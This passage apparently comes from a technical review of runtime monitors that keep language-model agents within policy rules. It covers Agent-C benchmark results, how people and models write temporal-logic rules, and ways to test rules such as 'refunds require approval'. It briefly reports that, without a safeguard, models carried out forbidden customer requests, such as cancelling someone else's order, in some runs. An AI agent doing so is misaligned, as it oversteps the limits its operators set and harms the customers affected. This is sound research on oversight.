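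If Agent-C has access to the model's word probabilities, it then goes back to the start of the tool's name and lets the model write a different call. Otherwise, it has to prompt the model again from the beginning. With Qwen3-8B, going back led to better results than prompting again (42.1% against 36.5% on retail tasks) and needed 40% less output.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows keeps the run compliant. For obligations, the guarantee covers runs that end normally. A run that stops with an unmet obligation ends in an error state.

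They tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, using models from 2025. In the table, "compliant" is the share of runs that broke no rule, and "successful" is the share that broke no rule and also completed the task.

| Model and safeguard | Retail, compliant | Retail, successful | Airline, compliant | Airline, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
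| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

The 100% figures mostly follow from the design, so the columns for successful runs are more informative. Agent-C raised success in every case compared with no safeguard, by a wide margin for Qwen3-32B and by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points for the two stronger models, but AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B. The measure also favours safeguards, because a run that completes its task but breaks a rule counts as a failure. In the later conference version, Kamath and colleagues report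 lower overall success rates but similar gains, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

In another 17 retail tasks, a simulated customer pursued a forbidden goal, such as cancelling someone else's order. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of runs and GPT-5 did so in 3.9%, while neither model did so in any run with Agent-C.

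With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without a safeguard, 409 under AgentSpec and 494 under DynaGuard. These times cover whole tasks, including rewritten calls and any extra steps the agent took, so they do not show how much time the solver needed. Peak graphics memory use was about 3% higher with Agent-C than without a safeguard, and 20% higher with DynaGuard, which runs a second language model.

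### What the evaluations compare

No published study appears to test past-time and future-time versions of the same rules on language-model agents. Kamath and colleagues compare Agent-C with safeguards that differ from it in several ways, including what their rules can express and what happens after a refusal. Sankar and colleagues compare LeanGuard with Progent and ToolSafe. Neither Progent nor ToolSafe significantly changed the share of runs with a forbidden call.

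The closest thing to a controlled comparison tests whether a checker needs the history of calls. Xiao and colleagues constructed four runs in which every call is harmless on its own but the order or number of calls breaks a rule, for example when a refund is issued without an earlier policy check. ContrAgent, their future-time system, caught all four violations, while a checker that examined one call at a time caught none. The design of the runs guaranteed this result, and a past-time monitor with equivalent rules would also have caught all four.

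Equivalent rules refuse the same actions, so an experiment comparing them would have to look for differences in how long the checks take, how well the model responds to the explanation of a refusal, and, most importantly, how often the people or models who write the rules get each version right.

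## How reliably people and language models write these rules

"Always (pay implies once verify)" stays close to the English rule "pay only after verifying the customer", while "not pay, weak-until verify" restates it as a ban on paying that lasts until verification. Anand and colleagues mention this directness as the benefit of having "once" in MENTOR's rule language. The two main experiments on people who write temporal rules did not test whether past-time operators also lead to fewer mistakes, because they used only future-time operators. They do show which mistakes people make, so one can ask which of those a past-time rule would prevent.

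### Experiments on people

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misunderstand LTL. The team began the work after attending a talk on robot planning where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the speaker's introduction to LTL. A first round with 90 students produced the questions. Three later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 more students. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas, and judged whether a formula was true of a given trace.

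| Participants | Wrong answers, formula to English | Wrong answers, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and writing is what a rule's author has to do.

About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 later ones confused "until" with "weak until", thinking "A until B" could be true even if B never happens. Someone who believes this may write a prerequisite as "not pay until verify", which wrongly requires a verification in every run. The past-time version has an advantage here because it doesn't involve choosing between the two operators.

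The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For the ban on payments after closing, someone might write "always (close implies not pay)" instead of "always (close implies always not pay)". The shorter formula forbids only an event that is both a closing and a payment. The past-time version of this mistake is leaving out "historically", which gives "always (pay implies not close)" and has the same flaw.

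Some participants also applied a condition to the wrong event, for example by assuming that the right-hand side of "implies" refers to the next event. People writing past-time rules can make a similar mistake about whether the history includes the current call, as in the single-use rule that blocks every payment.

Operator names also caused confusion. In the modelling language Electrum, the "next" operator was named "after", and some students wrote it between two statements, as in ordinary English. Greenman and colleagues renamed it "next_state" for the last round. "Once" could cause similar confusion, since in English it can also mean "one time only" or "as soon as". Dogwood's name, "formerly", seems less likely to be misread.

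Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, tested rules closer to those for agents. They randomly assigned 215 students in Vienna to one of three languages:

- LTL with future-time operators;
- specification patterns, which are fixed phrases such as "a precedes b";
- Event Processing Language (EPL), in which the author gives a rule an initial truth value and lists the event patterns that change it.

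Each student had 90 minutes to formalize five rules on paper, with notes allowed. The rules came from lending, surgery and building work, and four of the five included a prerequisite, such as evaluating the risk of a loan before signing the contract. Three experts graded syntax and meaning separately. The table gives the average score for meaning, not the share of fully correct answers. The last row overlaps with the other two.

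| Participants | LTL | Patterns | EPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 50% | 38% |
| Master's students | 31% | 47% | 50% |
| Students with at least a year of industry work | 31% | 49% | 44% |

Czepa and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on reading rules, in which 216 participants judged whether a given truth value was correct for a rule on a given trace. Patterns were again easier than LTL.

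This is some evidence that direct wording helps. But "a precedes b" is shorthand for a future-time formula, so the benefit came from the phrase and not from past-time operators. "Once verify" might help in the same way, although even the students who used patterns scored only about half the marks.

Experts also confuse the two versions of until. Czepa and colleagues give the example "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened" and call "not activity 2 until activity 1" a correct translation. By their definition of "until", a run in which neither activity happens violates the formula, though the English sentence allows such a run.

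### Translation by language models

Studies of language models usually measure how often a model's formulas are well formed and how often they have the right meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that translations tend to be well formed but often have the wrong meaning. On one benchmark it cites, 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a language for describing planning tasks, had the right meaning.

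*LTLGuard* (2026) found a similar gap for LTL. It combines small open-weight models with symbolic checks and counts a formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to the expected one. With Mistral-7B, one version of the system produced well-formed formulas in 92.8% of cases but correct ones in only 38.5%. On its own, the model scored 10.0% and 7.1%, respectively. The best version for Qwen2.5-14B raised its share of correct formulas from 68.5% to 78.6%. These figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Scores also depend on the sentences tested. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which uses requirements from several fields, notes that some older translation systems were designed for simpler commands, mainly for robot navigation.

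A low score can also reflect ambiguous English. If a sentence has two fair readings, a model whose answer follows the one the scoring doesn't expect counts as wrong. Greenman and colleagues had the same problem with people. Some took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light must first be off, and the researchers labelled such answers reasonable variants.

Other mistakes are clearly about logic. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested models on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The models were good at picking out the individual statements but often combined them wrongly. In one case, a model treated "unless" as "not", when the word meant "until a condition occurs". Policies often use "unless" for prerequisites, as in "do not pay unless you have verified the customer".

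*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested models with a few examples in the prompt, using only the operators "always", "eventually" and "until". For one requirement, the models often wrote "implies" in the wrong direction. This mistake could easily happen with past-time rules too, because English tends to put the steps in order ("verify, then pay") while the formula starts with the payment. The study also found that regular structure mattered more than apparent complexity, which may favour the fixed form "always (action implies condition)".

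### How three systems translate policies

MENTOR divides the translation among three language-model agents. The translator writes rules from the manual and the list of tools. The evaluator writes test traces from the manual and labels each one compliant or non-compliant. An ordinary program then applies the rules to the traces and reports any mismatches with the labels to the translator, which can revise the rules or contest a label by citing the manual. The orchestrator settles the disputes that remain. The loop ends when the rules' results match the labels or after a fixed number of rounds.

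Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the rules correct. In their main experiments, Claude Opus 5 ran the loop, so the translator and the evaluator may well misread a sentence in the same way. If both treat any earlier approval as enough, no test trace will produce a disagreement.

They judged the translations by how well the agents then performed. The agent Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of operations tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but on only 34% with rules written by Qwen3.8. They also compared the loop, across four agents in four domains, with a simpler method that gives the model four or five test cases as examples. Both methods produced rules for AgentSpec. The loop's rules led to better results in six of the 16 combinations, worse results in seven and equal results in three, so the loop had no clear advantage, at least for these rules.

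Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can also translate plain English into Agent-C's rules, but their own sample rules leave out details of the policies. The shop's policy lets the agent identify a customer by email or by name and zip code. The printed rule for viewing an order accepts only an email lookup, so on its own it would block the agent from viewing orders for customers identified by name and zip code. Another policy allows refunds to "an existing gift card". The printed condition only checks that the payment method contains "gift_card", so it would accept someone else's card unless the tool itself checks the owner.

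In *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Amazon describes a translation in four steps:

1. A model splits the document into single rules.
2. It sets aside rules that Dogwood cannot express, such as "act in the customer's best interest".
3. It translates the rest, using the names of the agent's actual tools.
4. A compiler checks the syntax and the names, and the model gets a limited number of attempts to correct any errors.

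The compiler cannot check whether a rule has the intended meaning, so Amazon advises the document's owner to compare each rule with its source sentence. Amazon's guide includes worked examples but no accuracy figures.

In one example, a refund of more than $500 requires a supervisor's approval for that charge within the last 30 minutes. The generated rule checks for one positive response in that period, so it would allow several refunds on one approval, and a later refusal by the supervisor would not cancel the approval. This is a fair reading of the sentence but may not be what the bank wants. Amazon's advice on wording covers time windows, thresholds, whose actions count, and whether attempts count or only successes, but not whether someone can withdraw an approval or whether a refund uses it up.

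### "Refunds require approval"

The problem is easier to see in a shorter sentence. Suppose a shop's whole policy is "refunds require approval", and each refund is a "pay" event. The table gives three readings of the policy and the decisions each produces on the trace approve, pay, pay, revoke, pay.

| Reading | Condition at each payment | First payment | Second payment | Third payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
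| Someone has approved at some point | once approve | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The approval has not been revoked | not revoke since approve | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Each refund needs its own approval | yesterday (not (revoke or pay) since approve) | allowed | refused | refused |

The three rows differ, so this trace distinguishes the three formulas. A shop manager who has never seen a temporal operator can pick the right row.

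Asking two separate questions is even simpler. May the agent make a second refund after one approval and one refund? May it make any refund after an approval is revoked?

| Second refund on one approval? | Refund after revocation? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | once approve |
| yes | no | not revoke since approve |
| no | no | yesterday (not (revoke or pay) since approve) |
| no | yes | yesterday (not pay since approve) |

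The last row shows a fourth reading, in which each approval covers one refund and revoking it has no effect. Few shops would want this, but an author who forgets about revocation when writing the single-use rule gets this formula. The five-event trace wouldn't expose the mistake, because the first payment uses up the approval before it is revoked.

Software can find such questions by running the monitors for the candidate rules side by side. Each of the first three conditions needs one bit, which makes eight combinations, but only four can occur:

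- 0, 0, 0 before any approval, when all three rules refuse a payment;
- 1, 1, 1 just after an approval, when all three allow one;
- 1, 1, 0 after a payment under a standing approval, when only the single-use rule refuses;
- 1, 0, 0 after a revocation, when only "once approve" allows a payment.

The last two combinations are the situations in the two questions. A longer trace cannot reveal another difference between these three rules, because every trace leads to one of the four combinations. If two rules give the same result in every combination that can occur, they are equivalent, and the author does not need to choose between them.

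### Testing a finished rule

Short traces also catch many of the mistakes found in the studies. The table shows faulty versions of the rule "pay only after an approval", each evaluated at the first event of a finished run.

| Mistake | Faulty formula | Test trace | Policy | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "until" instead of "weak until" | not pay until approve | verify, close | allows it | false |
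| missing "always" | pay implies once approve | verify, pay | forbids it | true |
| reversed "implies" | always (once approve implies pay) | approve, pay | allows it | false |
| missing "once" | always (pay implies approve) | approve, pay | allows it | false |

Only the first mistake is specific to future-time logic. The next two are hard to make in a language like Dogwood, where the author names the action and writes only the condition, without having to write "always" or "implies". That advantage comes from the precondition form, which suits past-time conditions.

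To check a rule this way, the rule's author needs at least one run that the policy allows, one that it forbids, and one in which the restricted action never happens. Greenman and colleagues suggest that some of their participants' errors might have disappeared if the questions had also asked for a trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't. The author should label the runs before seeing the program's results, so that a plausible-looking rule doesn't influence the labels. The benchmark in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies example traces with its sentences and formulas, but all of these come from only 43 templates.

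The test runs also need more detail than "approve, pay", which cannot show whether a rule wrongly counts a request the supervisor turned down, or an approval for a different refund, as approval. Two more runs would cover these cases: "ask for approval of refund 17, supervisor says no, pay refund 17" and "supervisor approves refund 17, pay refund 18". The policy forbids both, so a rule that allows either one is matching the wrong events, even if its temporal operators are right.
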